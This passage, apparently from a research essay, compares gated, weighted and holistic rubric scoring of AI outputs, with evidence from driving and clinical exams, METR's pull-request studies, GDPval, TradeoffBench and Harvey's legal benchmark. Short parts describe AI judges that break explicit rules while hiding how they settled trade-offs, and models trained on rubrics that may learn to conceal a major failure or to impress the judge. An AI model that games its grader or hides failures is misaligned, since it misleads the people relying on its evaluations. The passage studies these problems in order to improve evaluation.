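Some of the gains are small, and the comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model. But it is direct evidence that a gate can improve training when the kind of criteria stays the same and only their enforcement changes.

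A veto also amplifies a constraint that is wrong, as Li and colleagues point out. In another variant, the judge did not have the reference answers, and human reviewers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions about loopholes, compared with 99.1% when it had them. The model trained this way scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training with no added constraints, though it did better on Arena-Hard.

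Training can stall when every answer in a group gets zero, which is mainly a problem with all-pass scoring. If 10% of answers meet a single essential criterion, all sixteen answers in a group fail it about 19% of the time ($0.9^{16}$). If half of answers meet it, this almost never happens, and $S$ still separates the passing answers from one another.

### Gates in examinations of people

Examiners use gates when one mistake can injure someone. According to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate for a British driving licence can make up to 15 driving faults and pass, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure, however well the candidate drives in the rest of the test.

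The official *Guide to assessment and marking* explains the difference with examples. A candidate who misjudges the distance of an approaching car and makes it slow down, without compromising safety, commits a driving fault. Pulling out of a junction without looking properly is a serious fault, even if it puts nobody in actual danger. A driving fault can also become serious if it is repeated, such as habitually failing to check the mirrors. The gate therefore applies to a level of risk, not a fixed list of errors, and the examiner has to decide the level of each fault.

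In *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, Nwokoma, Anyasi and colleagues (2023) tested 62 health workers in Nigeria who were learning to provide a hormonal intrauterine device. The workers counseled an actor playing a client and practised insertion and removal on mannequins. To pass each part, they had to complete at least 80% of the ordinary steps and 100% of the critical steps on a fixed list.

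The average score was 94%. Two people failed their first attempt because they missed critical steps during insertion, not because their scores were low. One cut the strings of the device incorrectly. Both passed on their second attempt.

The insertion checklist marks 15 of its 38 steps as critical. If every step had equal weight, someone who missed only one critical step would score 97.4%. With an 80% pass mark, no set of weights could ensure that missing any one of the fifteen meant failing. The study used this examination to assess training, not to certify workers. To earn a certificate, workers had to pass supervised sessions with three real clients, which their mentors assessed with the same checklist.

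The Nigerian rule combines a gate with an ordinary pass mark. Under this rule, answer A fails the ambulance rubric because it doesn't advise calling an ambulance, and answer B fails because it meets only 63% of the lesser criteria. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but misses three of the lesser criteria passes.

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto applies a gate before an overall judgment when it tests its own emergency physicians. *Development and implementation of a novel, mandatory competency-based medical education simulation program* (Pirie, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2021) describes the hospital's annual training, in which physicians practise procedures such as inserting a chest tube. The checklist for each procedure prints the most important steps in bold. An instructor judges competence using a global rating, a single overall score on a short scale, but can't rate a physician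 who missed a bold step as competent. Physicians who miss one repeat the test.

Under all three rules, a person can pass with many small mistakes but fails for a single critical one. The use of these rules shows that examiners consider gates workable, but none of these sources tests whether people who fail a gate later cause more harm than people who pass.

### Formatting slips and missed diagnoses

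All-pass scoring fails a response for a formatting slip just as it does for a missed diagnosis. Harvey's benchmark is open to this objection because, according to Grupen and colleagues, its criteria check formatting choices as well as facts, conclusions and deadlines. A memo that finds all nine legal issues but breaks one formatting rule gets the same result as a memo that finds none.

The argument for all-pass scoring supports a gate on the nine issues, but not on all 57 criteria. A badly formatted table is easy to notice and fix in minutes, but a missing risk can ruin a deal and is hard to notice. LawNext, a legal news site, also cautions that the benchmark reflects choices about good legal work by a company that sells legal AI. Under all-pass scoring, a memo can fail for departing from any one of those choices.

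Defenders of gates can reply that a gate should cover only named criteria and leave the rest to the weighted score. The difference is large on long rubrics. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing any given criterion, independently of the others. It completes 91% of tasks when the gate covers nine criteria ($0.99^{9}$), but only 56% when it covers all 57 ($0.99^{57}$), mostly because the list is so long.

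All-pass scoring can also be too lenient, since it checks only what the rubric lists. A memo could meet all 57 criteria and still contain an invented contract clause. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey's benchmark that keeps the all-pass rule and also gives a task zero for any material hallucination, meaning a significant claim the model made up.

Narrow gates need a test for which criteria to include, and Maloo has a good one. Each mandatory criterion in KWBench must correspond to a specific mistake with a concrete consequence, such as a weakness that an employee could use in court. Few formatting criteria would meet this test. Experts who disagree about the ideal answer may still agree that such a mistake would be serious.

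KWBench doesn't apply the test consistently, though. One of the five mandatory criteria in each task checks simple facts from the documents, such as stated figures or the names of the people involved. Maloo argues that a model that gets these wrong hasn't read the material. That will often be true, but a model could also recognize the trap, give sound advice and get no credit because it left out a figure the reader already had.

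The wording of a gate can cause the same problem. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* advises rubric writers to specify how urgent the case is and what level of care the patient needs, then accept any route that provides it. A gate worded "Tells the user to call 911" would give zero to an answer that correctly tells someone in London to call 999. "Tells the user to get an emergency ambulance now" would pass that answer and still protect the patient.

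## The case for holistic judgment

A gate that accepts only 911 can be reworded to accept 999 as well, but only after someone notices the mistake. Defenders of holistic judgment doubt that a rubric writer can foresee every way an answer might fail, so they want the judge to give a verdict first and the reasons afterwards.

In the earlier example of the father with chest pain, an answer might tell the user to call an ambulance and ask about the father's medicines, but tell the user to write out the list before calling. A judge who checks one criterion at a time could mark both criteria as met. A doctor who reads the whole answer would see that it delays the call.

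### What a list of criteria leaves out

The fullest version of this argument comes from university teaching. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of grading work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. In analytic grading, the teacher judges the work on each listed criterion and combines the judgments, usually with a formula. In holistic grading, the teacher grades the work as a whole and then looks for the criteria that explain the grade. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many works different grades even if graders made no errors.

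One reason to judge holistically is that any rubric includes only some of the possible criteria. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such rubrics and could have found more, so some essays will succeed or fail on a criterion the rubric leaves out. Experts can also recognize some qualities that they can't put into words, and those never appear in a rubric.

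If a teacher notices a decisive point that the rubric doesn't list, using it breaks the promise to students that only the published criteria count, but ignoring it produces a grade the teacher believes is wrong. Benchmark judges are freer to use unlisted points because nobody has made that promise to the models. They still need to hold every model to the same standard, which is harder if they add criteria as they read.

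Formulas also miss combinations of criteria. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, any of which could matter in a way the separate verdicts don't show. Twenty criteria form 190 pairs, including the one in the example above, where asking about medicines is helpful unless it delays the ambulance.

Sadler objects to adding up marks for the same reason that defenders of gates do. If an essay barely addresses the question, good presentation can't make up for that, and giving credit for the presentation "misleads the student". A gate requires someone to name the essential criterion first, but Sadler suspects that experienced graders apply such thresholds intuitively, perhaps without knowing their own rule.

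The article proposes a demanding test for a list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that falls short on one of the criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them and still not good. The ambulance rubric fails the second half of this test, because the answer that asks for the medicines first is strong on every criterion and still not good.

According to Sadler, teachers who disagree with the calculated grade often adjust the marks on the criteria until the total matches their overall view. The rubric then records a holistic judgment that it appears to have produced. Sadler bases this on conversations with academics and doesn't measure how often it happens.

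Sadler also acknowledges weaknesses in holistic grading. A run of excellent essays makes the next mediocre one look worse. What a teacher knows about a student can influence the grade, standards drift over a long session, and some graders are biased by race or gender. Sadler concludes only that holistic grading deserves more investigation.

In studies of expert judgment, simple formulas have sometimes predicted outcomes as well as experts or better, which is a harder problem for holistic judgment. Sadler replies that those studies don't carry over to grading, where there is no independent outcome to check a grade against. That is plausible for an essay on Hamlet but less convincing for medical advice, where an evaluator could in principle find out whether patients got help in time.

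### Experts comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, used overall verdicts. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation read the request, ranked unlabeled deliverables, one of them by a human professional, and explained their choices. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three experts graded each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

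Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested in 2025, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Few rubric writers would have thought to forbid black squares, but anyone who opens the file sees them. Once the researchers knew about the squares, they eliminated them by prompting the model to inspect its files before submitting them.

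The win rate still combines different qualities into one number. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude came first in the overall verdicts. An accountant who cares much more about correct figures than layout might want the opposite ranking, and the win rate doesn't show how much accuracy the experts were willing to give up for better slides.

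The result of a comparison also doesn't show whether a deliverable is usable. The researchers asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% judged the work unfit for use. Roughly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. In the remaining 23%, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work.

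That last figure fits the overall rate of agreement between two experts, which was 71%. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them on 66% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues released the grader because experts are slow and expensive, but they don't consider it a full substitute.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Software maintainers judge whether work is usable each time they review a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared that judgment with automated tests in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each task, then ran the tests that the project's developers had written. The model passed all the tests in 38% of its runs.

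The researchers then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, including four that had passed every test. None was ready to merge. All four needed better tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly even though it had passed the tests. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours these tasks took the original developers.

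The review that METR describes as holistic was closer to a short rubric. The reviewers checked for five named kinds of failure and accepted a change only if it had none of them, which is all-pass scoring with five criteria. The study is good evidence that a test suite can miss failures that make work unusable, but weaker evidence that no list could catch them, since the reviewers caught them with a list of five.

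The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), comes closer to a true overall verdict. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed changes much as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested improvements. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades solutions with automated tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests.

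To measure how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

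In a small check for valid changes that the tests had wrongly rejected, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. They found such a change on only one issue. Failing the tests was therefore a reliable sign of bad work, although passing them was weak evidence of good work. This supports using the tests as a first filter, then having a maintainer judge the changes that pass.

The maintainers' verdicts are also imperfect, since they rejected almost a third of the human changes that their projects had accepted. On average, they rated those changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. METR also points out that the models, unlike most human developers, got one attempt and no feedback, and that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may do better.

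Most of the maintainers' reasons for rejection fit into a few groups, such as poor code quality, breaking other code or not solving the issue. A rubric could include "code quality", but to score it, someone would still have to make an overall judgment about whether the code was good enough for that particular project.

### The same argument from a company that sells legal AI

Thomson Reuters argues for holistic review of legal work and has a commercial interest in the result. It sells CoCounsel Legal, an AI system for lawyers, and its rival Harvey publishes the benchmark with all-pass scoring described in the previous section. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* covers a study by the testing company Vals AI in which Harvey had the best AI score on five of the six tasks it entered and CoCounsel had the best on the sixth.

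*Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) introduces the company's own benchmark, CoCoBench. Attorneys wrote its hundreds of tasks and drafted and reviewed a reference answer for each. Automated checks grade every run, and experienced attorneys also review the work for correctness, completeness, readability and "overall judgment", meaning whether the work as a whole is fit for professional use.

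A second post, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), explains why yes-or-no criteria aren't enough. Two memos may both mention the right legal standard, but one only states it while the other applies it to the facts and deals with competing interpretations. A criterion that checks for a mention gives both the same credit. A memo can also make a true statement and cite a real case that doesn't support it, so each looks correct on its own but the connection between them is wrong.

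CoCoBench's automated checks already cover the failure in this second example, with separate categories for invented authorities, missing citations and claims attributed to the wrong source. Once lawyers had recognized the failure, someone could write a criterion for it, just as OpenAI's researchers could write a prompt against black squares. Overall review may therefore be most useful for finding failures to add to the next version of the rubric.

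The published results are less informative. Attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours, and preferred it to the reference answer on nearly 40% of them. Alexander presents this as evidence that the product can produce work lawyers could use. But the figure doesn't show how many of the other answers were unusable, and the post doesn't compare CoCounsel with competing products.

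### A judge with no rubric and a judge who reads all of it

"Holistic" can describe two kinds of judge. One sees only the task and the answer, as in the early chatbot evaluations that Chen and colleagues classify as holistic. The other also reads the whole rubric, then gives a single mark without adding up points. The 1-to-10 marks in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from the second kind.

Sadler objects both to lists that omit criteria and to formulas that add up scores for the listed ones. A judge with no rubric avoids both. A judge who reads the rubric but doesn't use the formula is still limited by the list's omissions, unless the instructions invite the judge to consider other problems.

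Reading the rubric helps a judge who lacks expertise. A judge without it has to know that crushing chest pain with heavy sweating may be a heart attack in order to fail answer A, which never mentions an ambulance. The rubric supplies that knowledge, but it also lists nineteen other criteria, all of which answer A meets, with no instruction on how to weigh them against the one it fails.

Clinical examiners also give overall verdicts, called global ratings, and developers can use a judge's single mark as a reward in training. In all these uses, the judge has to weigh good points against bad ones, and the final mark doesn't show how the judge weighed them.

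### How an overall verdict can hide a trade-off

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. They call it "silent value completion" when a judge names one anyway without stating the extra assumption behind the choice. In their opening example, two answers explain how to get to campus. One describes two travel options with costs, and the other recommends one option in a few words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria, so either can win 0.70 to 0.30, depending on how the criteria are weighted.

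Their test, TradeoffBench, compares pairs of answers on five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be +1 if only answer A meets it, −1 if only answer B does, and 0 if there is no difference. The judge must follow this rule:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{A} & \text{if some } x_k = +1 \text{ and none is } -1 \\ \text{B} & \text{if some } x_k = -1 \text{ and none is } +1 \\ \text{equal} & \text{if every } x_k = 0 \\ \text{undetermined} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

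The last case is a conflict, where each answer is better on at least one criterion. The instructions forbid the judge to settle it by weighting the criteria, prioritizing some over others, or counting which answer wins on more of them.

In the main experiment, the judges were six open-weight models that answered without a reasoning phase. They received only the five comparisons, already marked correctly, and not the answers themselves, so they couldn't misread a text. All six were right every time on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and the 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

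When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, only about a quarter of the original choices (577 of 2,233) stayed the same. One model, GLM-4-9B, picked the first answer in both orders on 766 conflicts. But all 577 stable choices went to the answer that won on more criteria, which matches the majority vote that the instructions had banned. No choice stayed the same when the criteria were evenly split.

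A majority vote is the same as a weighted score with equal weights. With $d$ criteria, the difference between the two answers' scores is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k$$

which is positive exactly when A wins on more criteria than B. This is how compensation can return after an evaluator has abandoned the weighted score. In the ambulance example, answer A does better on seven lesser criteria, answer B does better on the ambulance, and they are equal on the other twelve. A majority vote chooses A by seven to one. The original rubric at least gave the ambulance twice as many points as anything else, and it published those points, so a reader could see why A won and object. A judge who simply returns "A" leaves nothing to object to.

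Reasoning almost eliminated the problem on bare comparisons. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on five criteria, in three formats and both orders. When the results conflicted, the models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments with reasoning enabled and in about 21% with it disabled.

Judges had more difficulty when they had to read the answers and assess the criteria themselves. On 200 conflicts from the benchmark, each shown in both orders, GPT-6.1-sol followed the explicit rule every time, but two smaller reasoning models broke it in 8% and 21% of cases. When the instructions left trade-offs open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 44% of cases. In about two-thirds of those (29.8% of all cases), it reported that each answer was better at something but chose one without stating the assumption that decided it.

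The researchers also used real chatbot answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They selected 23 pairs on which all four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, four reasoning models named a winner in 36% to 86% of their valid judgments. This time the models applied the rule correctly, but they applied it to their own verdicts on the criteria, which differed from the people's and didn't conflict.

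| Material and instructions | Judges | Conflicts with a winner named |
|---|---|---|
| Bare comparisons, trade-offs forbidden | Six models without reasoning | 9% to 81% |
| Bare comparisons, trade-offs forbidden | Three models with reasoning | 0.02% |
| Benchmark answers, trade-offs forbidden | Three models with reasoning | 0% to 21% |
| Benchmark answers, trade-offs left open | GPT-6.1-sol | 44% |
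| Real chatbot answers, trade-offs forbidden | Four models with reasoning | 36% to 86% |
| Benchmark answers, "which is better overall" | Six models without reasoning | 97% to 100% |

The last row is closest to ordinary holistic judging. The six original judges read the rubric and both answers, and could choose either answer or declare a tie. On 849 conflicts, they almost always chose a winner. They could return only a verdict, so nobody could see what tradeoffs they had made.

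People make similar trade-offs. Pan and colleagues analyzed 30,425 human comparisons from the HUMAINE dataset, in which each person judged two chatbots on four criteria and also named an overall winner. When three criteria favored one chatbot and the fourth favored the other, people chose the chatbot that won on three in 96% of cases, excluding ties. They did so in 211 of 225 cases even when the fourth criterion was "Trust, Ethics & Safety". These were comparisons of ordinary conversations, and a slight preference on safety is very different from a missing ambulance. People may also have adjusted their verdicts on the criteria to fit their overall impression, as Sadler says teachers do. Still, the figures give little reason to think that an overall verdict automatically protects the criterion that matters most.

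MultiPref found that people's overall choices matched their own verdicts on the criteria much more often than they matched other people's verdicts. When a person's own verdicts all favored the same option, their overall choice went against those verdicts only 0.6% of the time. The disagreement rose to 28.8% when the researchers used the average verdicts of the other three people instead, and it was similar when they used a single other person's verdicts.

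Defenders of holistic judgment have a good reply to part of this criticism. TradeoffBench counts any winner in a conflict as a violation, so a judge who preferred answer B because it calls the ambulance would fail, even though choosing sensibly between conflicting criteria is the reason for having a judge. The bare comparisons also left out the names of the criteria, so the judges couldn't have known that one was more important. The experiment shows that a judge may decide by a simple count, but it can't show that a capable judge who understood the emergency would do so.

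Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators separate the steps. The judge assesses the criteria, a fixed rule determines what follows from those assessments, and someone openly states any further trade-off. In the ambulance example, that statement would describe a gate, meaning that no number of lesser criteria can make up for missing the ambulance. An evaluator who wants to keep the overall verdict could require the judge to name the failure that decided it, so readers can check whether it was the ambulance or the tone.

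### What would settle the disagreement

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators rarely justify their choice between rubric scores and comparisons of whole answers. They published 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences from practicing attorneys on 30 legal tasks so that researchers could test both methods on the same work.

The case for holistic judgment depends largely on how often a high score hides failed work. If answers that meet 90% of their criteria are nearly always usable, weighted scoring does little harm and keeps the benefits of partial credit. If many of them are unusable, defenders of weighted scoring have to explain why anyone should rely on the score to decide what to use.

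Examiners have long used checklists, critical steps and global ratings side by side to assess people, so their results can show which method best separates competent candidates from incompetent ones. Gates on essential criteria depend on whether experts can name those criteria in advance and judges can apply them without failing good work. Holistic judgment is most useful where experts or judges can't do this.

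When developers train a model on rubric scores, it may learn to satisfy many small criteria and get better at hiding its failure on a major one. A model trained on overall verdicts may learn to impress the judge.

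## How far high criterion scores and finished tasks diverge

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is useful for finding high scores on failed work because evaluators publish two figures for the same legal tasks. The criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria met, and the task pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. The best models now meet about 96% of the criteria but pass about a quarter of the tasks.

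### From a partner's request to a verdict

Each task imitates a law firm partner assigning work to an associate. The agent gets a roughly fifty-word instruction and a folder of documents, and has to produce something a partner could review. In the acquisition task described earlier, the agent has to work out which files to use, because the folder holds eight important contracts along with files that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

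Some of that task's 57 criteria are simple, such as Grupen and colleagues' example of noticing that a license stops being exclusive after a change of control. Others require the memo to add up the financial exposure across all the contracts, or to reconcile their conflicting definitions of "change of control". For each of the nine legal issues, separate criteria cover the underlying facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action.

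The first public set, released in May 2026, had 1,250 tasks and just over 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. In June, *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. Mercor, another benchmark company, runs a leaderboard called *Harvey LAB* that now lists 1,749 public tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, or about 57 per task.

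For rankings, evaluators use a private set of 120 similar tasks. Under Harvey's rules, two LLM judges check the work against every criterion. The final score is the average of the two judges' task pass rates, so a task that only one judge passes counts as half a pass.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published in late May, reported the first scores, which were very low. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the most tasks, at 7.1%, while GPT-5.5 finished 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash finished 0.8%.

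### What an unfinished task scores

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results for 44 models as of November 19. Google's Gemini 4 Argon met the most criteria (96.3%) and finished the most tasks (27.1%).

These two figures are enough to calculate how an unfinished task scores on average. Let $C$ be the criterion pass rate and $T$ the task pass rate. Finished tasks score 100% by definition, so if every task counts equally, the average share of criteria met on the unfinished ones is

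$$\frac{C - T}{1 - T}$$

For Gemini 4 Argon this is (96.3 − 27.1)/(100 − 27.1), or 94.9%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other leading models.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks finished | Criteria met on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 94.9% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 95.0% |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 94.5% |
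| Muse Ember | 95.6% | 25.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 93.6% |

A memo that meets 95% of its criteria is typical of the unfinished work on this benchmark. A pass mark of 80% or 90% would accept a lot of work that fails Harvey's own standard.

The two measures also rank the models differently. Muse Ember is fifth by criteria met but tied for second by tasks finished. The model it ties with, Muse Spark Open, isn't in the top five by criteria. Qwen 4 Max meets slightly more criteria than Muse Ember but finishes fewer tasks.

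These differences are small, though. Two judges graded each model pass or fail on 120 tasks, giving 240 verdicts per model. Gemini 4 Argon received 65 passes, Muse Ember 60 and Qwen 4 Max 51. A task pass rate of 25% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points, so another set of similar tasks could easily reorder these models. The evidence for a wide gap between criterion scores and task pass rates is much stronger than the evidence for the change in rank.

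Criterion and task pass rates also peaked in different legal fields when Vals AI averaged them over all models. Criterion pass rates were highest in intellectual property and corporate mergers, both at 94.8%, while the task pass rate was highest in energy and natural resources, at 30.5%. Each field has only a handful of private tasks, so a few short rubrics in energy could fully explain the difference.

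### Why the test runs can't be combined

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports much worse results from an earlier run in July. Of the 28 models tested, 13 finished no tasks. Claude Fable 5 finished the most, 17 of 120 (14.2%), and met 93.6% of the criteria. Only three other models met more than 90% of them.

Some of the difference between the July and November figures is surely progress, since the November models are newer, but the two companies also ran different tests. In July, Artificial Analysis used its own harness (the software that runs the agent and supplies its tools), which replaced Harvey's tools and document-writing scripts with a single tool for running code. It also required the exact file name, so a good memo saved under the wrong name failed. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded everything.

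Vals AI kept Harvey's tools, scripts and two-judge rule, but made some fixes. For example, if a model stops without declaring that it has finished, the harness prompts it to continue instead of ending the run. Harvey had also removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks, each of which would have made its task impossible to pass.

Harvey attributes the differences between outside results and its own to harnesses and judges, and uses the Vals AI scores for comparison because they follow its own method more closely. Vals AI warns against comparing its results with those of Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which replaces the July version, has newer tasks, three judges and a check for hallucinations, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

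| Run | Judges | Best model | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May 2026 | Several model families | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1, early December 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8%, with no material hallucination |

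Merging the runs would give a misleading picture of Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 finished 14.2% of tasks in July, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, finished 5.0% in the Vals AI run. A merged chart would make it look as if Anthropic's models had lost most of their legal ability in four months.

In every run that reports both measures, the leading models meet more than 90% of the criteria but finish fewer than a third of the tasks.

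### The arithmetic of sixty criteria

Much of this gap is a consequence of long rubrics. Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of meeting each criterion, and missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss another. Its chance of meeting all $n$ criteria is then $p^n$. With Gemini 4 Argon's 96.3% and the 60 criteria of an average public task, that gives

$$0.963^{60} \approx 0.104$$

So by this formula the model should finish about 10% of the tasks, but it finished 27%. The average task would need only about 35 criteria for the formula to give 27%.

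One explanation is that failures cluster. If a model makes most of its mistakes on a few hard tasks, it completes more of the others without any. The rubrics add to this clustering, because a memo that misses a legal issue fails every criterion for that issue.

But uneven rubric lengths would have the same effect, even if failures were independent. A model that meets 96.3% of criteria would then have a 47% chance of completing a task with 20 criteria and a 2% chance with 100. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60 criteria, but the model would finish 24.7% of the tasks. This split is hypothetical, but rubric lengths do vary. The tasks Harvey wrote to train its own model, which have the same structure as the benchmark's, average 50 criteria, and the largest have hundreds.

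The invented split comes surprisingly close to the results for several models:

| Model and run | Criteria met | Expected if every task has 60 criteria | Expected if half have 20 and half have 100 | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, Vals AI | 96.3% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember, Vals AI | 95.6% | 6.5% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Vals AI | 94.6% | 3.6% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
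| Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis, July | 93.6% | 1.9% | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Artificial Analysis, July | 91.1% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 7.5% |

Missed criteria may still cluster in some tasks, but the task pass rate alone can't establish how much they do. To measure that, someone would have to publish the number of criteria missed on each task.

The sample task allows a rough check on one kind of clustering, where the model misses either every point in an issue or none. If all misses were like this, a model scoring 96.3% overall on nine issues of about equal size would find all nine about 71% of the time ($0.963^9$). The observed rate is only 27%, so many of the misses must be isolated points.

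A mixture of overlooked issues and scattered misses fits Gemini 4 Argon's two figures better. If all tasks were like the acquisition task, both figures would be consistent with the model overlooking an entire issue in about one task in seven and otherwise missing scattered points. The one-in-seven estimate would be lower if uneven rubric lengths explain part of the result. On these assumptions, most unfinished memos mention every issue but get some detail wrong or leave it out.

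### What a missed criterion might be

Such a detail can still matter a great deal. A memo that describes a contract correctly but calls a deal-breaking clause low risk misses one criterion, and so does a memo whose only error is a wrong heading. The two memos score the same on both published figures.

The figures are therefore very weak evidence of how often a high score hides an essential failure. At 60 criteria per task, Gemini 4 Argon misses about 2.2 on average, or about three per unfinished task. Suppose each task has one essential criterion and the judges make no mistakes. The model could then have failed the essential criterion on every unfinished task (73% of all tasks) or on none, with the same criterion pass rate and task pass rate.

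The 73% figure is also not a safe upper limit, because the judges can be wrong in both directions. They hide a failure completely when they wrongly pass an essential criterion, and they make the gap look worse than it is when they wrongly fail good work. With 60 criteria per task, even rare errors of the second kind add up.

Grupen and colleagues found some evidence that the agents could have avoided part of the misses. Agents that checked their draft and then changed it had a task pass rate 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while the rate for those that never reviewed their draft was 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model finishes 7.1% of tasks. But they are only correlations, since better models may revise more, and a revision can fix a deal-breaking error as easily as a missing citation.

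Harvey trains its own model, Tenet, with a reward that partly depends on how many underlying legal issues the work solves, counted separately from the share of criteria met. Harvey could also publish this count for every model on the leaderboard, which would be more informative because it would distinguish memos that overlook an issue from those that lose a point on presentation.

### Damaging answers on purpose

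You can also find out what a score responds to by changing an answer in a specific way and seeing whether its score moves. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness*, using HealthBench and WildBench, another popular rubric benchmark, which covers general questions. They took answers that an LLM judge had already scored and damaged them in three ways: reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, and adding irrelevant ones. A sound scoring method should lower the score in every case.

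Scores fell sharply as the share of sentences with reversed meanings grew, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Padding had much less effect. Often, more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score dropped by a quarter.

The padding result fits the medical answer described earlier, in which the instruction to call 911 came after a page of text. Irrelevant sentences don't remove any required points, so a rubric that covers only those points gives no reason to deduct marks.

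The result for reversed sentences is more reassuring, but it is an average over whole answers. If the HealthBench slope is the change in score per share of sentences reversed, then reversing one sentence in an answer of twenty lowers the score by about two percentage points. That sentence might be a remark about staying calm or the instruction to call an ambulance. A single slope for all sentences can't show how far the score drops when the ambulance instruction is reversed. To test whether scores hide essential failures, researchers would have to reverse only the essential sentence in each answer and report that result separately.

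*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, which kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two model families, Gemma and LLaMA. They had another model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite and checked the rewrites by hand. An answer that meets a criterion should fail its opposite, so the judge should have changed its verdict. It did for only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the LLaMA pairs.

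Together the two experiments suggest that a judge can notice a bad answer without paying much attention to what the criterion requires. Such a judge might still produce a reasonable average, because good answers generally meet more criteria, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether an answer met the one criterion that matters. Stronger judges may follow the wording better, but how reliable they are on essential criteria is a separate question.

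### Counting serious errors beside the average

Counting serious misses directly is the surest way to separate them from trivial ones. In GDPval, experts did this on a small scale by looking for catastrophic errors in GPT-5's losing deliverables. Artificial Analysis's new version of the Harvey test does it for every model.

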